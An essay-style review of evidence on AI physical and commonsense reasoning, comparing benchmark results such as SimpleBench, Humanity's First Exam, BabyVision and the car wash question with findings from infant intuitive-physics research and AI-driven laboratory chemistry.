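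The correction settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour, but it leaves open how many targets the A-Lab made, because the two sides count differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues do not, since order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The new analysis answers the complaint about poor fits more directly than the complaint about order. 36 is a reasonable count of powders with roughly the intended composition and structure, but the number that match the exact crystal in the database is lower and may be much lower.

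The original claim still appears despite the correction. A summary line on the corrected paper mentions 41 novel compounds, and *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), a review from October, calls the 57 targets novel.

The A-Lab's failures came in expert interpretation rather than physical work. An experienced chemist would have asked what else could explain the pattern. The robots, which engineers had designed for a few fixed movements, impressed the critics. This result does not fit the simple view that AI excels at expert judgement and struggles with physical tasks. It is also weak evidence about frontier models, because the A-Lab did not use one.

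### Frontier models in the laboratory

By 2026, general-purpose models were directing research on the scale of the A-Lab. In one project, OpenAI connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, an AI system that controls an automated laboratory belonging to the company Molecule.one. *GPT发AI原创新成果了* (听雨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes who did what. The researchers asked for an improvement to some important class of reactions and wrote the prompts for proposing and scoring ideas. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research plans, and the researchers chose four from near the top. Maria turned each plan into detailed instructions, ran the experiments and sent structured results back to GPT-5.4, which decided what to try next.

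The most surprising plan concerned Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen. Drug chemists use it often, but it gives poor yields with primary sulfonamides, which belong to a family of compounds found in many medicines. GPT-5.4 identified this weakness on its own and suggested adding a mild oxidant called TEMPO, which the chemists had not expected. TEMPO worked best of the ten oxidants tested. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions with yields above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. When human chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand, yields improved in 11 and more than doubled in eight.

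Maria ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds, which would take a chemist running three a day, 250 days a year, more than 13 years. GPT-5.4 contributed a useful and non-obvious idea about a known reaction, and the result is a better method for making compounds, not a new compound. In the biggest human intervention, a person had to veto a solvent that might have reacted dangerously with one of the strong oxidants used for comparison.

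A later project with Google DeepMind comes closer to discovering new substances. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that Gemini 4 and Maria conceived and validated a new process in 31 days. The process joins two common kinds of starting material, amines and aldehydes, then removes the nitrogen atom between them, leaving a structure linked through carbon. Most of the products do not appear in two large commercial catalogues, according to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*. Absence from a catalogue is the kind of evidence that misled readers of the A-Lab paper, but confusion is less likely here because, as Latturner pointed out in the earlier dispute, a small change in a molecular compound's composition usually alters its crystal structure and properties in obvious ways.

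Сизов (2026) reports in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* that the AI helped choose the field of research, planned the experiments and analysed the results, but that the project would have failed without people. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, said that laboratory work is built around humans and that automating it exposes many details nobody had paid attention to. His company spent years building a laboratory that an AI model could use. Much of the physical understanding in these results therefore lies in the design of the equipment.

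An experiment can also confirm that a reaction worked without confirming the model's explanation of why, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, points out. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes SynAgent, a system meant to test the explanation too. It uses language models to state a hypothesis about the process and then test conditions that should fail as well as conditions that should succeed. In 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a known material, SynAgent found that good crystals began to form abruptly above a threshold temperature and grew best between 650 and 690 °C. The A-Lab's critics had asked for the same effort to prove oneself wrong, but SynAgent applied it to one variable in one material, which is much easier than identifying an unknown powder.

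AI systems have identified millions of stable inorganic structures, but laboratories had made only several hundred by the time of *From prediction to realization*, a review of the field. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a test from the start-up Discovered Materials, models search for new materials that could insulate computer chips while conducting heat away from them. All seven models tested found candidates that passed the computational checks, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged four per run, but only one candidate from any model had a plausible synthesis route.

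### Chemical knowledge and laboratory images

Chemistry tests that don't involve laboratory work show a similar division. ChemBench, which Mirza, Alampara and colleagues published in 2025, has more than 2,700 questions about chemical knowledge and reasoning. On average, the best models outscored the best human chemists in the study, but they failed some basic tasks and were often overconfident. MaCBench, a related benchmark from the same year, tests multimodal models on the images and data that chemists and materials scientists work with. The models were nearly perfect at naming laboratory equipment and reading standard data, but they struggled with spatial reasoning and combining information from text and images. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies.

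More recent results come from Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of scientific images whose published examples are mostly from biology. It has 161 tasks, and a model gets credit for a task only if it answers correctly in all three attempts. The models could run code and use tools to enlarge or process the images. On 6 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score, 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%.

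The models fall short partly because they are inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, so roughly 12% were tasks it could do but did not do every time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, also solved about three quarters at least once but scored only 45%. Each model failed about a quarter of the tasks on every attempt.

On one task, a model failed despite careful work. The task was to estimate the weight of the protein in a faint spot labelled 22 in a picture of a gel, a slab in which proteins separate by size. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also answered correctly, after measuring the spot's position against the scale. Grok 4.7 drew grids and reference lines and looked at the image 20 times, but answered incorrectly. It appears to have measured the position of the printed number and its arrow instead of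 the spot they pointed to.

Grok interpreted the scale correctly and could read a weight from it, but it misidentified which mark on the picture was the protein. Reading a gel takes training, so not every attentive adult could answer this question. But the error has something in common with GPT-6 Astra's mistake about the falling letter, where the model also applied the relevant rule to the wrong position.

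## What simple physical reasoning is and how it is tested in children

Intuitive physics is the set of expectations people have, without formal study, about how objects move, collide, and support or hide one another. Babies show it before they can talk, reacting when an object seems to appear or vanish by magic, as Balaban, Smith and colleagues (2024) note in *Electrophysiology Reveals That Intuitive Physics Guides Visual Tracking and Working Memory*. Tests of intuitive physics can easily measure knowledge of textbook physics, eyesight, motor skill or vocabulary instead.

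People learn the concepts and equations of textbook physics deliberately, and these sometimes contradict intuition. In 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked university students to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube. Many drew a path that keeps curving, but the ball goes straight. Doing well in mechanics is therefore a different skill from judging where things will land.

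Infants can fail a test of physical reasoning because they don't see the scene well enough. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes an experiment in which girls aged 4½ months were surprised when an object seemed to roll through an obstacle behind a screen, but boys of the same age were not. Depth perception from two eyes matures later in boys, so they could not tell whether the obstacle stood in the object's path. With a clearer layout, both boys and girls detected the problem at 2½ months. GPT-6 Astra's mistake about the falling "T" may also be a failure of perception rather than of physical reasoning.

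Motor skill matters because a baby who cannot lift a cloth has no way to show what she expects to find under it. Vocabulary can also be a misleading measure of physical reasoning, because infants have physical expectations before they have words for them, and a language model can use "support" and "collide" correctly and still misjudge a particular scene.

### Object permanence

Object permanence is the belief that objects continue to exist when they are out of view. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants acquire it at about nine months, because younger babies don't try to retrieve a toy from under a cloth. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, suspected that younger babies have difficulty with the action itself. Retrieving the toy takes one movement to remove the cloth and another to grasp the toy, and babies only begin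 to combine movements in this way at about nine months. A test that requires them only to look would therefore be fairer.

In the experiment, a baby sat on a parent's lap and watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. The swing repeated until the baby grew bored and looked much less, which psychologists call habituation. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it touched the box. In the impossible event, the screen completed its swing, apparently passing through the box, then swung back to reveal the box intact.

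The babies had already seen the full swing many times, so those who forgot the hidden box should look longer at the shorter swing, which was new. Those who remembered the box should look longer at the full swing, and the 21 infants, who were about five and a half months old, did.

Baillargeon (1987) tested younger infants in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*. An experimenter secretly lowered the box out of the way on a platform, and observers who could not see the events timed each look. The average looking times were:

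| Group | Full swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box behind screen | 29.2 s | 17.7 s |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 s | 16.2 s |
| 3½ months, box, quick to habituate | 23.8 s | 14.7 s |
| 3½ months, box, slow to habituate | 23.5 s | 27.7 s |

Without a box, the infants had no preference for the full swing, so the movement alone does not explain the result. The youngest infants as a group showed no reliable difference. Baillargeon divided them into quick and slow groups only after looking at the data, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but a new sample of 24 infants showed the same pattern.

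### Support, collision and conservation

Psychologists have since used the same method, known as violation of expectation, for many other physical events. In a 1993 experiment summarised by Margoni and colleagues, Needham and Baillargeon tested whether infants expect an unsupported box to fall. Infants aged 4½ months watched a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it, and in both cases the box stayed where it was. They looked longer at the floating box, but this difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box. From about six months, infants also notice when a box stays up with only a small part of its base on the platform.

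Kotovsky and Baillargeon's 1994 collision test required infants to compare sizes. Eleven-month-olds first handled three cylinders of different sizes and weights. They then saw the medium cylinder roll down a ramp and knock a toy bug halfway along a track. Next, some saw the large cylinder knock the bug to the end of the track, while others saw the small cylinder do so. Those who saw the small one looked longer, as if they had expected a lighter object to have less effect. In another version, the medium cylinder had already knocked the bug to the end, so infants had no reason to expect that the small one wouldn't. These infants looked equally long whether they saw the large or the small cylinder.

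Conservation of quantity is the understanding that an amount stays the same when only its shape or arrangement changes. In Piaget's test, a child sees two identical glasses of water and agrees that they hold the same amount. The experimenter pours one into a taller, narrower glass and asks whether the amounts are still the same. Most children of four or five say that the tall glass has more. Children usually begin to answer correctly at about seven. They answer the equivalent question about number, which uses rows of counters, correctly a little earlier. Piaget found that children came to understand conservation of weight at about nine or ten, and of volume at 11 or 12.

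The age at which children pass these tasks depends partly on how the tasks are worded and staged. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson had a "naughty" teddy bear disturb one of two equal rows of counters, apparently by accident. Many more children aged four to six said the numbers were still equal when the bear moved the counters than when an adult deliberately spread them out. A child may reasonably assume that an adult who rearranges something and repeats a question wants a different answer. Some children therefore fail conservation tasks because they misunderstand what the experimenter is asking.

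### What looking times can establish

The simplest objection to looking-time studies is that infants look longer at whatever is visually new, or at something familiar that they are still taking in. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) tested this in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* They habituated each of 36 infants to one of three versions of the screen event, then showed them all three and a fourth. They concluded that novelty and familiarity determined the looking times. Margoni and colleagues reply that, if so, infants who were slow to habituate should have looked longest at the familiar full swing, but in Baillargeon's data it was the infants who habituated quickly who did.

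A larger analysis supports a separate effect of surprise. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, covering expectations about people as well as objects. For each study they calculated two differences:

surprise effect = looking at unexpected event − looking at expected event

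novelty effect = looking at expected event − looking at last habituation event

Infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. The novelty effect was about the same size, at 0.24, but the two effects varied with different factors. For example, only the novelty effect was larger in studies that habituated infants fully. This is hard to explain if surprise is only a reaction to visual novelty. The true surprise effect may be smaller than 0.29, because one of two statistical checks suggested that journals had favoured positive results.

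An effect of this size reveals little about any one baby, so researchers draw conclusions about groups. If looking times followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen look at an unexpected event would be longer than a randomly chosen look at an expected one only about 58% of the time. Researchers also can't rank expectations by strength, as Margoni and colleagues acknowledge, because twice the difference in looking time does not mean that infants were twice as surprised.

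Other measures do not always agree. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* reports evidence of object permanence from pupil size at 18 months but not at 10. Paulus (2022) argues that violation of expectation relies on so many questionable assumptions that infant researchers should abandon it. That seems too strong given the controls and the combined data, but the evidence for the youngest ages is less secure than textbooks often suggest.

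A successful search is better evidence than a long look because the child has to choose one place, and the experimenter can mark each child right or wrong. A correct verbal answer also shows what the child expects, especially if the child explains why. A long look shows only that something about the event held the infant's attention. Because it comes after the outcome is visible, the infant may have noticed that something was wrong without having predicted what would happen.

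Search tasks are much harder for young children than looking tasks. In *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) turned infant looking-time experiments into search tasks for 153 two-year-olds. When a hidden shelf blocked a falling ball, the children failed to search in the right place. In *Looking and search measures of object knowledge in preschool children*, Hood, Cole-Davies and Dias gave each preschooler both kinds of test. All of them looked longer when a ball seemed to have passed through a wall, but only the three-year-olds mostly found the ball, and significantly fewer children aged two and a half did.

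However, failing a search test is weak evidence that a child lacks the knowledge. The child must imagine where the ball stopped, plan a reach and resist other tempting places, such as the one that was right last time. Baker, Gjersoe and colleagues point to the need to resist these places in *Inhibitory control interacts with core knowledge in toddlers' manual search*. Search tests are therefore more likely to underestimate children's understanding, while looking-time tests are more likely to overestimate it.

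### Core knowledge and mental simulation

One explanation for these early abilities is that infants start with them. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) proposes six systems of core knowledge for objects, places, number, geometry, agents and social beings. They work automatically and unconsciously, and she places them between perception and belief. The object system represents things as solid bodies that persist and move along continuous paths. Newly hatched chicks show some of the same abilities, which suggests that the system is ancient and does not depend on long experience.

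The system also has odd gaps. In one experiment, a toy duck and a shoe came out in turn from opposite sides of a screen. Ten-month-olds were no more surprised to find one object behind the screen than two, although other tests showed they could tell the duck from the shoe. They tracked objects by position and movement and ignored what kind of thing each one was.

The main objection to Spelke's theory, made by Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), is that calling knowledge innate does not explain how it develops. A second objection comes from work on AI. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. V-JEPA has no built-in knowledge of objects, yet it picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on one benchmark. Garrido and colleagues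 conclude that core knowledge need not be built in. Their result shows that a system can learn such expectations, but it is not evidence that babies do. On two other benchmarks, a smaller version of V-JEPA did no reliably better than untrained networks on solidity, one of the principles best supported in infants.

The simulation account is about how physical reasoning works, whatever its origin. In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people run something like the physics engine of a video game in their heads. They showed adults pictures of block towers and asked whether each would fall. Their computer model made a slightly inaccurate copy of the tower, to reflect the limits of human vision, let physics run forward and counted the fallen blocks. It repeated this k times and averaged the results:

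predicted collapse = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) / k,

where fⱼ is the share of blocks that fell in run j. The model's predictions followed people's judgements closely, including some of their mistakes. A tower that is stable but looks precarious collapses in many of the inaccurate copies, and people also tended to expect it to fall.

The curved paths that students drew for the ball are a problem for this account, because a simulator that roughly obeys Newton's laws should have predicted a straight path. Drawing the path may engage explicit beliefs instead of the simulator. Mary Kaiser and colleagues found in 1985 that people judged such paths better when they saw them in motion. But if simulation explains the successes and another process explains the errors, proponents of the account need to specify in advance when each one operates. Simulation is also compatible with core knowledge. Spelke considers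 a physics engine a useful model of her object system, though she notes that its proponents have not explained how such an engine first forms in an infant's mind.

### Comparing a child with a model

Researchers comparing children with a language model should give both the same task, because small changes can alter what it measures. For example, a conservation question asked in words leaves out the sight of the tall glass, which is what misleads a five-year-old. Descriptions of Piaget's experiment are probably also in the model's training data, so researchers need versions of the test whose answers the model cannot simply recall.

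Children and models should also have the same information. Infants in these experiments usually watch real objects in three dimensions and sometimes handle them first, and handling can make a large difference. Before about 11½ months, infants do not normally notice when a green ball passes behind a narrow screen and comes out red. Margoni and colleagues report that infants of 10½ months did notice if they had held both balls beforehand. A model that receives a few still frames has less information than either group of infants. One remedy is to test children and models in the same virtual world.

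Comparisons between children and models should also account for how each one answers. Garrido and colleagues measured V-JEPA's surprise as the distance between what it predicted and what the video then showed, where a large distance is roughly analogous to an infant's long look. They could not do this with Gemini 1.5 Pro or another language model, so they asked each which of two videos was impossible. Both scored close to chance. The language models may have lacked the expectation that the impossible video violated, or they may have been unable to report it, just as a two-year-old can stare at an impossible event and still search in the wrong place. Scoring rules also differ. Baillargeon excluded five infants from her first 1987 experiment, mostly for fussiness or drowsiness, whereas a benchmark normally counts every wrong answer.

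Finally, a claim that children can solve a problem should specify their age and how they answer. Children pass tests of whether a solid barrier stops a ball at a few months old if the test measures looking, but at three years old if they have to search for the ball. They grasp conservation of liquid at about seven and of volume at 11 or 12. BabyVision, a picture benchmark, at least makes the comparison explicit by including scores from children of several ages.

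## Everyday physical questions asked in words

When a physical question is asked only in words, a model cannot misread a picture. But people rarely state every fact the answer depends on, because they leave out what everyone knows. A model that fails to supply a missing fact can reason correctly from the rest and still give an absurd answer.

### The car wash question

One question of this kind spread online in early 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive?

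The car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. The question omits the car's location, but a person wondering whether to drive presumably has the car with them. Walking would leave the car behind, so the owner has to drive. The answer would be the same whether the car wash was five metres or five kilometres away.

The typical wrong answer is that the person should walk, because fifty metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel and is healthier. This would be good advice for someone buying a coffee at the car wash, but someone who wants to wash their car has to take it there.

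Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports what happened when he put the question to each model once and then ten more times. The models had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. In the first round 11 of the 53 chose to drive. The ten repeats gave these results:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
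| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

In the repeats, the models gave 106 correct answers in 530 attempts, or 20%, only slightly below the first round's 21%, though Wunderlich describes the repeats as worse. A single attempt can be misleading for an individual model. Perplexity's Sonar was right in the first round and wrong in all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right six times. Twenty models answered correctly at least once in the repeats, but only five did so every time.

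Some of the explanations were strange. Sonar's one correct answer relied on the argument that walking burns calories, that producing food uses energy, and that driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In the repeats it gave the same argument but concluded that the person should walk. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still chose walking.

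The settings probably account for some of the failures. Wunderlich used each provider's defaults, and by default some models don't reason at length before answering. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, and the non-reasoning version was never right.

People did less well than one might expect. When Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, 71.5% chose driving. Rapidata recruits people through optional short surveys in mobile apps, so they had little reason to think hard about the answer. Some may also have assumed that the car was already at the car wash. The wrong answers hardly show that more than a quarter of adults don't know that a car wash needs a car. A model's wrong answer deserves the same caution, although 33 models failed ten times out of ten, which is harder to explain than one careless answer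 on a phone.

Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* later polled 35 models, and 22 still chose walking while 12 chose driving. The models in Wunderlich's test are several versions behind the leading models of late 2026, so his figures cannot establish whether the best current models still make the mistake. Testing those models would not entirely settle the matter either, because the question is now famous and may be in their training data along with its answer.

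### SimpleBench

A large set of questions gives a steadier measure than one famous puzzle. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* introduced a benchmark of text questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording that need no more than a high-school education. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. The standard prompt tells the model to pick the most realistic answer, a mild hint that a purely mathematical answer may be wrong.

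In one published question, Beth puts four whole ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five cubes per minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. How many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute?

No whole cubes are left, because a pan that is frying an egg is hot and even the last cubes have been in it for a minute. A reader who only does the arithmetic will answer 20, or perhaps 11. Four minutes at an average of five makes 20 cubes, and 20 − 4 − 5 leaves 11 for the third minute. The question mentions the egg only in passing and never mentions melting. As with the car wash, the wrong answer comes from handling the numbers competently but ignoring what happens to the objects.

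Early models did very badly on SimpleBench. When it appeared in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had the best score of 13 models, 41.7%. GPT-4o later stood at 17.8%, barely above the 16.7% that random guessing would give, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%. A score below chance suggests that the tempting wrong options were doing their job. The best score then roughly doubled in two years:

| Date | Leading model | Score |
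|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The June figure comes from a newsletter by Doroshenko, which ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro second at 79.6%. The September figure comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. The human baseline is 83.7%.

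The human figure is much less precise than it looks. Tabbit notes that only nine people took part, each answering 25 randomly chosen questions. If we treat their 225 answers as independent, the standard error is

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points, and differences between the nine people could make it larger. The lead of Claude Fable 5.1 is 2.9 points. The best models have therefore caught up with this small group, but the data are too thin to establish that they have overtaken people in general. The score also mixes physical questions with social ones and trick wording, so a model could reach 86.6% while being noticeably weaker on the physical ones.

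### Changing a problem without making it harder

To check whether a model has understood a problem or merely recognised it, researchers can change details that should not matter. Someone who can work out how many apples are left in a basket can do the same with pears.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 school arithmetic word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Accuracy fell when the numbers changed, although the strongest models lost very little. It fell further when a problem included an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185.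 Even o1-preview, the best model in the study, lost more than 17 percentage points on problems with irrelevant details like this.

In the kiwi problem, the model must ignore a physical detail that the text mentions, while in the car wash problem it must supply one that the text leaves out. Both mistakes could come from the same habit of using whatever the text mentions, especially numbers.

Nezhurina and colleagues kept the difficulty fixed more strictly in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024). They told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asked how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is always Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. Only the numbers changed between versions, and they stayed too small to make the addition harder, yet success rates rose and fell sharply. This is hard to reconcile with a model that either grasps the family relationship and applies it every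 time or never grasps it at all.

A third kind of variation changes the correct answer. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman varied a standard test of whether one can follow another person's beliefs. In the standard version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly said that she would expect chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn. Answering correctly now required only one more fact, that people can see through clear plastic, but GPT-3.5 still said that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate.

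These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence of how to test models than of what current systems can do. A similar test for the car wash question would keep the distance at 50 metres but change the errand, for example to asking about opening hours, so that walking is the sensible answer. A model that had only memorised "drive" as the answer to a well-known puzzle would fail.

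### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues published the most recent large test, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026. It combines repetition with variation. They worked out a list of narrow skills from widely shared social-media posts about elementary AI mistakes and a trial set of 500 prompts. They then wrote new questions that each tested one skill, so that a failure would point to a particular weakness.

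Each seed question had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and at least one model on a trial panel had to get it wrong. The panel, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, answered each candidate question four times in May and June 2026. The finished test has 136 seeds, each with three variants, for a total of 544 prompts across 20 skills. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One family of questions asks about the colours of letters in a neon sign. Models answered each prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code.

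The scoring relies on pass@4, which needs one correct answer in four attempts, and pass^4, which needs four. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering a prompt correctly, independently each time. Then

pass@4 = 1 − 0.03⁴ ≈ 0.999999

pass^4 = 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885.

A model that looks almost perfect on one attempt would therefore make at least one mistake in four attempts on more than a tenth of such prompts. The main measure, family pass^4, is stricter. It requires four correct answers to each of the four related prompts, 16 in all. If errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%.

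Real models did much better than 61%. The five best had a pass@1 between 96% and 98%, and on average they got everything right in 85.8% of families. They beat 61% because their errors are not independent. A model that is wrong about a neon sign once will probably be wrong about it again, so its errors affect fewer families than they would if they were scattered. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, had a pass@1 of 97.8%, which is roughly 72 wrong answers over six attempts at 544 prompts. If those errors were independent, it would have a perfect record in about 70% of families, but it had one in 92.4%.

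That was the best result among 18 models. On the same measure, Faisal reports scores of 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model. The order at the top had not changed by 4 December, when *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) listed GPT-6.2 Astra first, GPT-6.2 Sol second and Gemini 4 Neon third. Rojas points out that scores also depend on how much computing effort a model uses for each answer. With only 136 families, sampling error alone gives GPT-6.2 Astra's score a margin of about four or five points either way, so small differences in rank mean little.

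A seed stayed in the test only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models' 96% to 98%. Nobody gave people the repeated test used for family pass^4, so the scores do not establish that people are more reliable than the best models. Someone who is right 90.8% of the time would probably not give 16 correct answers in a row very often. Kelly and colleagues are right, though, that a person would find many of the models' mistakes absurd.

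The exam can reveal little about physical reasoning in particular. Kelly and colleagues' category for common sense and physical reasoning, which covers basic physics, gravity and object permanence, contains only four families, or 16 prompts. Another two families concern cause and effect. A model that failed all four physical families and passed everything else would score 132 out of 136, or 97.1%, which is higher than any model has scored. A low overall score may have nothing to do with physics, since the exam also tests skills such as arithmetic and following formatting rules. Even a separate score for the physical category would be crude, because each family would be worth 25 percentage points. Outsiders cannot easily look for patterns in the questions, because 432 of the 544 prompts are private.

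Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 73% of wrong answers involved a visual perception error, including 31% that misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% that miscounted objects. Pictures accompany 316 of the prompts, and the other 228 are text only, so an average picture prompt produced at least about twice as many wrong answers as an average text prompt. Misjudging a position can make a physical prediction wrong, as it did with the falling letter "T", but it is a different failure from not knowing that unsupported things fall. More reasoning before answering also helped much less with visual errors than with text and symbols. The exam's results are fairly favourable to the leading models on questions asked purely in words.

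### Lacking an ability and using it unreliably

On Humanity's First Exam, the weakest model gave a full set of correct answers in only 18.6% of families, yet it solved 98.5% or more of them at least once. The top five models solved every family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the Family Reliability Gap and treat pass@4 as the upper limit of what a model can do.

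That ceiling is somewhat generous, because a model can be right by luck. Tossing a coin to answer a yes-or-no question gives a 94% chance of being right at least once in four tries. Sonar also earned a point for answering "drive", though its argument about food production showed no sign that it had considered where the car was. One correct answer is good evidence of an ability only when guessing is unlikely to produce it or when the explanation is sound.

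Repeated failure is not conclusive either. A model that would answer the car wash question correctly a quarter of the time has a 6% chance of being wrong ten times in a row, so a few of the 33 models with no correct answers may have failed by chance. More importantly, all ten attempts used the same wording and settings. A model may have learned that a car stays where it is parked but not use that fact when answering this question.

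Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar in a session published by Opper. It voted to walk and began to explain that 50 metres was too short a distance to drive. Partway through, it noted that the car had to be at the car wash and concluded that the person must drive, but the recorded vote was still "walk". The model had the relevant fact and could reason from it, but did not use it in time. A test that recorded only the vote would have made this look like ignorance. The same problem arises when children search for objects, since a two-year-old who looks for a ball in the wrong place may still know that walls stop balls.

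Researchers can distinguish a missing ability from an unreliable one by changing the conditions. If a model still fails when it has time to reason, when the wording changes and when someone asks directly where the car will be, it probably lacks the knowledge or cannot connect it to the problem. If any of these changes produces a correct answer with a sound reason, the model had the ability. By this standard, the better-documented failures on word problems in 2026 look mostly like unreliability. The evidence is weaker for physical questions than for elementary questions as a whole, because SimpleBench does not separate physical questions from the rest and Humanity's First Exam has so few of them.

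The distinction also affects what users can do about the errors. They can ask an unreliable model the same question several times and take the most common answer. If GPT-5 is right 70% of the time on the car wash question and its attempts are independent, a majority of five answers will be right about 84% of the time. For a model that is right 10% of the time, the same procedure lowers the success rate to under 1%, because correct answers are rarely in the majority. Such a model can sometimes reach the right answer, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which one it is.

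## Physical reasoning from pictures and video

To answer a question about a picture, a model must first identify what is in the scene and where, then work out what will happen. The car wash question didn't require the first step because its text already described the scene. When a model fails a test that uses pictures or video, researchers have to find out which step went wrong.

### Following lines and counting blocks

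Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, tested visual skills that children acquire early. Their benchmark, BabyVision, came out in January 2026 and has 388 questions, each with its own picture. The 22 types of question come from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They include following a line through a tangle, finding a way through a maze, matching a figure to its shadow and counting the cubes in a stack when some are hidden. None involves predicting what will happen next, so BabyVision tests the sight and spatial understanding that physical predictions rely on, but not the predictions themselves.

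Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1% on the full set. The models answered every question three times, at their highest reasoning setting where they had one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best with 49.7%, GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 got only 14.2%. Scores varied a lot between types of question:

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
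| Observing lines | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Connecting lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Mazes | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Counting 3D blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Views of a 3D object | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Paper folding | 95.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Logical patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

The first three types all involve following a line or path, yet Gemini's scores on them range from 13% to 83%. There are fewer than 18 questions per type on average, so small differences mean little, but a 70-point gap is too large to be explained by the small number of questions. In one example, lines led from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini matched the newspaper correctly but swapped the other two, because it changed lines at a crossing.

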